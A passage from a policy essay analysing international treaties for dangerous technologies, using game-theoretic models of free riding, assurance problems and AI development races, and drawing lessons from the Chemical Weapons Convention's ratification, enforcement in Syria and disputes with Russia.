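A framework convention tries to combine the two arrangements. Its members share a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties, and negotiate detailed rules one protocol at a time. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that this may be the most practical design for AI. They worry that the United States and its allies might otherwise write a treaty on the safety of AI models while China led a rival treaty on sharing AI's benefits. Both groups could accept one vague convention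 and settle the details later, when scientists understand the risks better.

But "later" can be a long time, as the dates they give show.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Gap between entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (1988) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | Under 4 months |
| Climate change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol (2005) | 11 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Paris Agreement (2016) | 22 years |
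| Biological diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms (2003) | 10 years |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources (2014) | 21 years |

The ozone agreement was quick partly because only a few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were expected soon. Agreements that took longer are probably a better guide to AI. Governments tend to choose a framework convention because they cannot agree on firm obligations, and that disagreement remains when they begin negotiating the protocols.

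The most detailed draft for AI is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It proposes a convention with up to nine protocols, on subjects such as access to AI, military use and the concentration of power. Governments would negotiate and sign each protocol separately, probably starting with one on safety.

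The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules. Developers of systems at the second level would need a licence based on common standards. Systems at the third level would be legal only in a joint international laboratory. Nobody could build the most dangerous systems until adequate safeguards existed. Governments would also have to cooperate with monitoring of AI facilities on their territory.

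All of these duties are in the safety protocol. The convention would contain aims, principles and a conference of the parties, and the draft suggests leaving other institutions until later so that states can agree quickly. A government with a leading AI company could therefore join the convention, sign the protocol on access to AI tools and decline the one on safety. It would have a seat at the conference and could say it supported safe AI without having to license any developers or admit anyone to its data centres.

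States have already used this freedom. Argentina and Canada, both large exporters of genetically modified crops, joined the biodiversity convention but have not ratified its protocol on trade in modified organisms. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on rich countries' emissions. Each state stayed out of the protocol that would have burdened it most. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that a core group might adopt the safety protocol first, but say it must eventually apply everywhere.

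Villalobos and Maas suggest several remedies. The main convention could include firm duties, and a way to verify them, wherever states already agree. It could also set deadlines for parties to negotiate listed protocols, and make access to markets or AI benefits depend on compliance. The deadlines would probably help least, because a government can negotiate in good faith and still refuse to ratify the result. Firm duties in the main text would close the loophole, but they would also give a reluctant power a reason to reject the whole convention.

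A framework treaty for several technologies could put the shared functions, such as warnings and emergency consultation, in its main text and leave inspections and numerical limits to protocols. Only the parties to a protocol should vote on it, so that a state outside the AI protocol could not block it. This would avoid the deadlock in Geneva, though it would not persuade states to join.

### The danger of too much power

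A central body might also make extreme measures too easy to justify. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments should treat humanity's survival as a matter of security, as they already treat the state's. Hobson and Corry worry that under such a policy, leaders could present something as a threat to survival to defend emergency measures that people would normally reject. A military threat is usually specific and may pass, but a risk can be distant and uncertain, so an emergency based on risk could continue indefinitely.

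Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for humanity. States have often committed violence in the name of humanity or civilisation, and a few powerful governments could present their own interests as everyone's. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on dangerous inventions as an example of this thinking, which they say leads towards worldwide surveillance and preventive policing. They do not claim that this will happen, and they credit Sears with bringing the question into the open.

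The worry applies to some of the proposals for a single framework. Kohler would let states compel a government that failed to act against an urgent risk, and the Regulatory Institute wanted surveillance of the oceans. The Canadian draft would give one laboratory the sole right to build some of the world's most powerful AI systems, so whoever controlled its council would have an extraordinary advantage.

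The best reply is that power over these technologies is already concentrated. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that a few people in a few AI companies make choices that could affect everyone, while most of the world has no say. Their draft would require restrictions to be proportionate to the risk and to infringe on state sovereignty as little as possible. A "globally representative process" would decide which worldwide risks to accept. A body bound by such rules could be more accountable than the companies or a powerful state acting alone.

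This answers the claim that central control is necessarily worse than the present situation, but principles alone would not restrain a powerful council. The Security Council, for example, used Resolution 1540 to impose duties on every country while leaving its permanent members' arsenals alone. Narrow legal powers would be better protection. Inspectors who check data centres should have no right to search laboratories, even if they work for the same organisation, and any emergency power should expire unless governments vote to renew it.

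## Why does one absent major power matter so much?

A treaty organisation has no authority over a state that never joined. The harm from that state's absence depends on how different states' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes several possibilities. Efforts may add up, as when several countries each emit less of the same gas. Everyone's safety may depend on the smallest effort, as when landowners each build part of an island's sea wall and one owner who builds nothing leaves the whole island open to flooding. Or only the largest effort may matter, as when one country develops a vaccine and shares it.

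When states give up a dangerous technology, each state's restraint may add to everyone's safety, or that safety may depend entirely on the least careful state. Governments have different reasons for staying out in these two cases, so the remedies differ.

### Free riding

A state free rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Suppose ten equal states could each give up a dangerous technology. A state that does so loses 3.5 units, perhaps in income or military strength. Each state that gives it up also makes the world safer, which is worth 1 unit to every state, including itself.

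If all ten states restrain themselves, each receives 10, gives up 3.5 and ends up with 6.5, compared with 0 if none does. But a state loses 3.5 through its own restraint and gains only 1 from it, so it is 2.5 better off refusing, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does best by refusing, yet all of them would be better off if nobody refused.

A treaty helps because its members can decide together. But as the economist Scott Barrett pointed out in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), no third party can enforce it. It therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

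Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) calculates how many members such a treaty can have, assuming that members do what is best for them as a group and each outsider does what is best for itself. In the ten-state example, members gain from restraint only if their number exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, which is 3.5. The treaty therefore needs at least four members, and under Barrett's assumptions it will not grow beyond four.

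| Members that restrain themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders |

With four members, each member gets 0.5 and each of the six outsiders gets 4. A member still does worse by leaving. The other three would each lose 0.5 if they carried on without it, so they would stop too, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. Outsiders also have no reason to join, because a fifth member would get 1.5 instead of 4.

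A treaty of all ten would be much better for everyone, but it would not last. If one state left, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each from restraint, so they would continue it, and the state that left would get 9 instead of 6.5. The members could threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left, but nobody would believe them, because carrying out the threat would reduce their own gain to nothing. Barrett also studied states that deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a defector later. With these numbers, the largest group that could sustain full cooperation in that case is again four.

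Barrett's model also separates free riding from cheating. He assumed that every member obeyed the treaty perfectly, and the stable treaty still had only four members. Better inspections could stop those four from cheating, but the six outsiders would still have no reason to join.

The four-member treaty gains the ten states a total of 26, out of a possible 65. Barrett found a more general pattern, which appears when we vary how much a state loses by restraining itself.

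| Cost of restraint to each state | Total gain if all ten restrain themselves | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain under that treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 85 | 2 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 65 | 4 | 26 |
| 8.5 | 15 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 9.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Every state joins only when the treaty's benefits barely exceed what members give up through restraint. One departure would then end the treaty, so everyone stays. If restraint requires little sacrifice, a few members will continue without the rest, so other states can safely stay out and rely on their restraint.

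Barrett acknowledged that these results depend on the states being equal. A major power may gain so much safety from its own restraint that it needs no treaty. Barrett found that the ozone agreement was partly like this, because every industrial country would have wanted to ban the worst chemicals even if no other country did. One absent state also does limited direct damage in this example. If nine states restrain themselves, each still gets 5.5, only 1 less than with all ten. The greater danger is that each of the nine has the same reason to leave.

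### When everyone has to join

Now suppose restraint is worth 10 to each state if all ten practise it, and nothing otherwise. This might be roughly true of a pathogen that would spread worldwide if any one laboratory released it. Each state still gives up 3.5 by practising restraint, so each again gains 6.5 overall if everyone joins.

If one state refuses, the nine that joined lose 3.5 each and gain nothing. No state will join if it expects another to refuse. But once all ten have joined, a state that leaves falls from 6.5 to 0, so no state wants to leave. This is an assurance problem, in which each state would restrain itself only if it were sure that the others would too.

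In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used a story from Rousseau to illustrate how one defection can ruin a joint effort. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but one who doubts that a companion will stay may chase a rabbit too. Voicing that doubt makes matters worse, because it gives the others a reason to doubt the speaker.

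A state that joins gives up 3.5 for a chance to gain 10, so joining is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others join is above 35%. If eight of them are certain to join and only the United States is in doubt, a 36% chance that it will join is enough. If all nine are in doubt and decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to join. But if a major power openly refuses, the chance is zero, so no other state should join.

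Experiments give some reason for optimism about cases like this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found that people free ride least when the smallest contribution determines the result and most when the largest does. But their subjects were individuals rather than governments, and none had to worry about being attacked by another player.

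Free riding and the assurance problem need different remedies. In the free-riding example, an outsider saves 2.5 by staying out, so the members must offer it a reward or threaten a penalty worth more than that. In the assurance example, states need either good evidence that the others will restrain themselves or an entry-into-force clause under which nobody has any duties until everyone has ratified, and no penalty is necessary. Reassurance does not help against a free rider, because it already expects the others to restrain themselves and is taking advantage of their restraint.

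Every state wants to avoid a catastrophe, but Barrett (2013) found that this shared interest produces an assurance problem only under certain conditions. If states know exactly how much activity will trigger a climate catastrophe, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, a treaty can easily coordinate them. When avoiding it is worth less, treaties typically fail. Uncertainty about the threshold is also a serious problem, because each state can hope that a little more activity of its own will do no harm. For advanced AI, nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is a single one.

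### Fear of a rival

In both ten-state examples, a state that stays out does not threaten the others, but a major power outside a weapons treaty might use the forbidden technology against its members. Even if it has no such plans, its rivals may not be willing to rely on that.

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, which Jervis called the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could attack German trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a threat.

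Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered three cases: only Britain builds a railway, only Russia does, or both do. He thought that if both built, Britain would spend a lot of money and be no better off, but that this was still better than letting Russia build alone, so he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, which would have left both equally secure at no cost.

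Adding this kind of rivalry to the free-riding example makes a treaty harder to start. Suppose each outsider's weapons also reduce every member's security by 1 unit. With six outsiders, each of the four members would go from 0.5 to −5.5. At least seven states would have to restrain themselves for any of them to gain.

According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A country that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does and respond. The United States could tolerate a few hidden Russian warheads because it would still have enough of its own to retaliate. If a lead of a few months in AI let one country disable another's defences, the other could not safely wait to respond. Governments disagree about whether AI could do this, but a government that believes it could will be very reluctant to stop developing AI while a rival continues.

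Americans had a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme to build it thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. The two sides disagreed about how much cheating or delay the country could survive.

Even trust between two governments may not be enough, because a leader who intends to keep a treaty cannot bind a successor who does not. If the treaty has a withdrawal clause like the NPT's, a new government could leave on three months' notice. The other parties have to consider this before they dismantle anything that would take years to rebuild.

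### How separate risks add up

The most important measure of global catastrophic risk is the chance that at least one state causes a catastrophe. Suppose each of ten states has an independent 5% chance of doing so over some period. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 59.9%, so the total risk is 40.1%. If nine states eliminate their risk and the tenth does nothing, the total falls to 5%, so a treaty without the tenth state would still remove most of the risk.

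The result is very different if one state poses most of the danger. Suppose a major power has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of the other nine states has a 1.5% chance.

| States that eliminate their own risk | Total risk, ten equal states | Total risk, one major power and nine others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 38.9% |
| Nine | 5% | 30% if the major power is the one left out |
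| One | 37.0% | 12.7% if the major power is the one that acts |
| All ten | 0% | 0% |

In the unequal case, the nine smaller states together reduce the risk by only 8.9 percentage points, while the major power acting alone would reduce it by 26.2. A treaty could therefore include nine-tenths of the world's countries and still leave most of the danger in place.

Nuclear weapons and frontier AI are closer to the unequal case. The United States and Russia own most of the world's warheads, and a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, develop frontier AI. Pathogens may be closer to the equal case, because a small laboratory in almost any country could cause a pandemic. If so, the absence of one major power would do less damage to a treaty on pathogens, but the treaty would need many more members.

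The calculation also assumes that the outsider would behave the same with or without a treaty. But companies and scientists might move there to avoid the rules. Barrett notes that negotiators of the ozone treaty had to prevent production from moving to countries outside it. In the unequal example, if such moves raised the major power's own risk from 30% to more than 38.9%, the world would be in more danger than with no treaty. It would take a much larger increase in the equal example, where the outsider's risk would have to rise from 5% to above 40.1%.

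Other states might also restrain themselves only if the major power does. If one of the ten equal states stayed out and two of its rivals then refused to join, the remaining risk would be 14.3% instead of 5%. The refusals could continue, because those rivals may have rivals of their own, as Pakistan has in India.

### A race with one team outside

In a race to develop a new technology, an outsider can also make the other competitors less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for AI, with several teams competing to build the first very powerful system. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

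Teams also differ from simple business rivals in how much they mind losing, which the model represents as a level of enmity, *e*. This ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount increases its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team was going to win anyway, which happens in one out of *n* cases when there are *n* equal teams. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). As long as that is below 1, the chance of disaster is:

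1 − µ/(*en*)

When µ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the chance drops to zero with two teams and 60% with five. In this model, more competitors and greater hostility both lead to less care, but the percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the right values of µ and *e*.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the risk when one competitor stays out of a treaty. If four of the five teams merged into one careful project, two competitors would remain and the risk would fall from 80% to 50%, assuming the merged team was no more able than the outsider. If the fifth team also joined, there would be no race and the risk would be zero. One outsider can therefore undo much of the benefit of cooperation, because the members have to keep up with it.

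Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. If two teams know each other's ability, the risk in the same example rises from 50% to 67%. But each team in their model makes a single decision about safety and cannot respond to what the others do, so the result may be a less serious objection to a treaty based on inspections than it seems.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about information, using a model in which two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking away becomes more attractive. Their model is a better guide to a treaty because states would watch each other for years and could change course. But if there is no agreement yet, knowing exactly how close a rival is could still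 tempt a government to race.

### Will any major power tie its hands first?

The R Street Institute argues that no major power will give up AI first, because a government that gave up a military technology would exchange the danger of the technology for the danger of facing a hostile state that still had it. R Street points out that Russia said it would not comply with a ban on autonomous weapons, and that the United States rejected a ban in favour of a code of conduct. It adds that more than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the landmine treaty.

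These examples are good evidence about weapons that mainly threaten the enemy. A country gains little safety by giving up its own landmines. But if a technology could destroy its owner, the owner has a separate reason to stop. For instance, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to.

How a government weighs these dangers can change the problem. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that can either race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or pause to make it safe. They assumed racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

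A simplified version with two equal states shows how each chooses between pausing and racing. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning. If only one races, it is certain to win. The table shows the average result for one state, depending on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be.

| What the two states do | Catastrophe as bad as winning is good | Catastrophe five times as bad |
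|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |
| It pauses and its rival races | −0.15 | −0.75 |

In the middle column, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the right-hand column, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, so the states face an assurance problem. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance problem when a state thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good.

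In both columns, R Street is right that a state should not pause while its rival races. But a treaty does not require either state to pause first, because both can take on the same duties on the same day. In the right-hand column, such a treaty would be stable if each state could check that the other had stopped.

Other researchers disagree about which column is closer to reality. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, argue that incentives will favour speed until governments share an understanding of the global risks and have ways to coordinate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think superintelligence is already an assurance problem. They argue that if it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could also lead to a great-power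 war or a loss of control. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case, using an example in which a state gets 5 points if both states cooperate but only 3 if it races alone.

These conclusions depend heavily on the numbers each team chose. Two of the seven researchers behind the superintelligence model work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition, though they accept that there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium. They also found cases in which the leading state pauses but the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. A treaty between the leaders would then need to include the trailing state as well.

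A leading state may have less reason to join than its rivals because it expects to win the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a state with an 80% chance of winning could gain from a treaty if it thought the risk of catastrophe was high enough. If it thought the risk was too low to justify joining, the state behind could offer concessions to make the treaty more attractive.

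Fudenberg and Koh's model provides a further test because it has no treaty. Two firms earn more as their AI improves, but once the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can persist. When it is high, racing no longer makes sense even for a selfish firm. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

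This result only partly answers the claim that rivals can never restrain themselves, because a country that falls behind might fear conquest, while a firm in the model earns less and can catch up later. That fear would make racing more attractive than it is in the model, especially if the country's leaders doubted that the disaster would happen.

Those doubts may be the hardest obstacle. If a government put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 2% instead of 15%, the simplified calculation would favour a mutual pause only if that government thought catastrophe was more than 24 times as bad as winning was good. One sceptical government could therefore keep racing even if its rivals were convinced of the danger and wanted to stop. The rivals would then have to race too or accept losing.

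Recent appeals in the AI industry fit an assurance problem, in which the parties need a way to slow down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of several competing companies supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools this would require.

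### How one objection can spread

As with Cribb's Earth System Treaty, each subject added to a single treaty can give a major power another reason to stay out. Suppose a government would gain 2 units from rules on nuclear weapons and 1 from rules on pathogens, but lose 4 from rules on AI. It would join the first two as separate treaties and reject the third, but it would stay out of a single treaty covering all three, because joining would leave it 1 unit worse off. Its objection to AI inspections would also keep its warheads and pathogen laboratories outside the agreement.

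The risk that a major power stays out of a treaty grows with the number of governments and subjects involved. Suppose the United States, China and Russia each have a 20% chance of rejecting the rules in any one field, and that these objections are independent. The chance that all three powers accept a treaty on a single field is 51%. The chance that they all accept a framework covering three fields is 13%. With three separate treaties, the chance that all three powers join at least one is 88%.

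Real objections are not independent. Other states could also make the whole agreement acceptable to the reluctant government in the first example by offering it a concession worth more than 1 unit. But they would have to find out what it really wanted, and it would have a reason to exaggerate its losses.

The assurance problem can also spread between fields. Suppose Russia accepted the nuclear rules only on condition that the United States accepted the AI rules, because it feared that American AI could help find its missile submarines. If the United States refused the AI rules, Russia would stop limiting its warheads. China might respond by building more warheads of its own, even though none of these governments had changed its mind about the danger of nuclear war.

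*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) proposed separate but linked agreements for individual greenhouse gases, partly because the trade restrictions needed to enforce one large treaty might not be credible. A framework convention with separate protocols would similarly divide the problem of dangerous technologies into parts that states could deal with separately.

Linking subjects can still give states a reason to cooperate, if exclusion from one benefit would hurt them enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) found in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared benefit, such as a stable climate, at best turns free riding into a coordination problem, in which states cooperate if they expect enough others to do so. The members of a single framework would therefore still need to persuade each other that the major powers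 would join.

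## What do the chemical and biological weapons treaties show?

The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, so neither treaty is missing a major power. People who think a wider agreement is possible often cite these two as proof that states can give up a whole class of weapon. Governments destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons under the chemical convention. But the Soviet Union helped write the biological convention and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history.

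### The chemical bargain

The chemical convention opened for signature in January 1993. Unlike the NPT, it gives all parties the same duties, including those that already have the weapons. A party must declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them, destroy both while inspectors watch, and let inspectors visit its civilian chemical plants. In return it gets the same commitments from the other parties, a right to their help if it suffers a chemical attack, and easier trade with them.

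Routine inspections cover only sites a government has declared. To deal with hidden sites, the negotiators added challenge inspections, which any party can demand anywhere in another party's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state can't refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and bargain over which rooms the inspectors enter.

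No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it knew where to look, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused state might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. The possibility of a challenge may have deterred some cheats, but nobody knows how well the procedure would work.

The convention also restricts trade with non-parties. A party may send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, only to another party, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, according to the text published by India's National Authority CWC. Since April 2000, three years after the convention took effect, parties may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals too widely for a similar ban. A non-party can still buy them if it certifies what they are for,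 who will use them and that it will not pass them on, according to the copy of the convention on Acts Online, a South African legal site.

These rules partly address free riding. A country that stays out loses some trade, and it loses more as more of its customers and suppliers join.

### The American vote of April 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. Neither the United States nor Russia had ratified by then, in October, though they owned nearly all the chemical weapons that governments later declared.

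Supporters in the US Senate used the trade restrictions as an argument for joining. The United States had wanted those rules to put pressure on countries such as Libya, but if it stayed out, they would apply to American exporters. In 1996 the heads of 53 large chemical companies had warned that the industry's position as "the world's preferred supplier" could be at risk. The Congressional Record (1997) gives an industry estimate that staying out would cost about $600 million a year in sales, out of chemical exports worth $60 billion.

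Opponents had a longer list of objections. In a speech in the Congressional Record, one complained that American taxpayers would pay a quarter of the cost of a new bureaucracy, that inspections would burden companies and might be unconstitutional, and that other parties to the treaty could use shared information to build weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the 29 April deadline artificial because the United States could ratify later.

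Heritage was right about the law, and a few months' delay would have cost exporters little, since the ban on Schedule 2 sales was still three years away. But if the United States had joined late, it would have had no vote in electing the first Executive Council and no citizens among the first inspectors. Senator Carl Levin urged his colleagues to let the country join as an original party, according to the Congressional Record.

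The Senate gave its consent on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, had announced his support that day. President Bill Clinton had told him in a letter that he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other parties used it to spread chemical weapons or weaken export controls. The United States ratified on 25 April, four days before the convention took effect.

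Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described the Senate's resolution, which contained 28 conditions, as one of "unusual breadth and scope". To satisfy one condition, Clinton certified, in a document reprinted by the Acronym Institute, that nothing in the convention obliged the United States to weaken its export controls. Another condition prohibited inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. In 1998 Congress also let the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, although the convention allows no such refusal. The United States had joined, but on terms that would make it harder to inspect than under the convention's own rules.

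The trade restrictions probably helped by giving chemical companies a reason to lobby for the treaty. But the expected loss was only 1% of chemical exports, and the United States had little to give up, because Congress had already ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its chemical weapons. A penalty of this size could influence a government that was already close to joining, but it has not persuaded Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join.

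Supporters had also argued that joining would give the United States leverage to make Russia destroy its huge stockpile, according to the Congressional Record. The Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* noted in 1996 that Russian officials had said Russia would ratify before the convention took effect. Russia missed that date but ratified on 5 November 1997, about six months after the United States. Pakistan and Iran had joined in the ten days before.

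This sequence fits an assurance problem but is weak evidence of one, because Russia had another motive. It could not easily afford to destroy its stockpile, and the United States later spent about $1 billion helping it do so.

### What the parties destroyed

Only eight of the 193 parties ever declared a stockpile of chemical weapons: the United States, Russia, India, South Korea, Albania, Libya, Iraq and Syria. Together they declared 72,304 tonnes of chemicals. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, which made up 94% of the total.

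Russia and the United States both missed the convention's final deadline of April 2012. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, and with that every declared stockpile had been destroyed, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). No other treaty has led the major powers to destroy an entire category of weapon under international inspection. But inspectors could watch the destruction only of weapons that governments had declared.

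### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stock by the following year. President Bashar al-Assad's forces continued to use sarin and chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands, according to investigators cited by L'Orient Today. Syria and its ally Russia denied this.

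From 2014, the inspectors listed 26 problems with Syria's declarations, and they had settled only seven by March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They could tell the declarations were incomplete, but they couldn't find the missing weapons while a hostile government controlled the country.

Other members had more success in establishing who was responsible. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW named culprits until 2017, when Russia used its Security Council veto to end the team's work. No OPCW member has a veto. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, not counting abstentions. In June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

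The resulting investigations could be precise. In January 2026 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, between 19:00 and 19:40. The attack injured 35 people and affected dozens more.

In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had punished a member in this way. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Assad's government did not open its hidden sites in response.

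Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that Syria had dozens of previously hidden chemical bombs and rockets, and in July its Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights, according to Newsday. The decision had 67 sponsors and passed by consensus, DW reported. In August Syria destroyed 42 of the munitions under supervision, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero.

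Much of the work remains. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 other sites may have been part of the programme. Even a cooperative government can be hard to check. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which they had asked Syria to leave in place. Officials said the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

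The OPCW may also lack the money to finish its work. In October 2026 its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that it was running out of funds because members, above all the United States, had not paid their dues on time. It might have to do less in Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. A major power can therefore weaken the organisation by paying late, even if it obeys the ban on chemical weapons.

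### Russia inside the chemical convention

The parties have done much less about Russia. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died. Britain blamed Russian operatives. Russia, which had never declared a Novichok programme, denied responsibility. The OPCW confirmed which chemical was used but had no mandate to identify the attackers.

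Two years later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an agent from the same family. Fifty-five states issued a joint statement about the case at the OPCW's 2021 conference, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, but they did not vote on a penalty. Navalny survived but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog.

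Epibatidine is more toxic than the nerve agent VX but, unlike VX, is not on the convention's schedules. The head of the OPCW said that any chemical used to poison people counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory. The general purpose criterion thus covered an unlisted poison, as its drafters intended, but it did not give anyone the power to investigate inside Russia.

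The war in Ukraine has produced the largest number of accusations, most of them about CS, a common tear gas. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under attack can't tell which gas it is and may respond with something worse. Ukraine says Russian forces use CS to drive its soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them.

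In May 2024 the OPCW considered the accusations "insufficiently substantiated". That November it confirmed that a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, according to Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent. Russia denies all this and says Ukraine is using banned chemicals.

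Two years after the first confirmation, a Ukrainian investigation with OPCW assistance connected the trench attack to the Russian military, partly through a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that appears to show a drone dropping the grenade. Quell (2026) reported in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that Ukraine counts 14,000 similar incidents during the war, including 3,000 in which soldiers needed medical care. The investigation examined one incident in detail, so it doesn't establish the total.

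The OPCW still cannot formally name the culprit. In March 2026 its director-general told the Executive Council that the 2018 mandate to assign blame covers only Syria and that members would have to create a new one for any other country. Officials from 34 countries and the EU had asked for one in November, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. The members have imposed one small penalty on Russia by refusing to elect it to the Executive Council four times in a row. In the latest vote it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*.

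Members of the convention could suspend Russia's voting rights by a two-thirds majority, as they did with Syria, and Russia could not veto the decision. But many governments would probably abstain to avoid a quarrel with a major power, and suspension would not stop Russian soldiers from dropping tear gas. The United States also carried out air strikes on Syria after chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018, but no government is likely to do the same to Russia.

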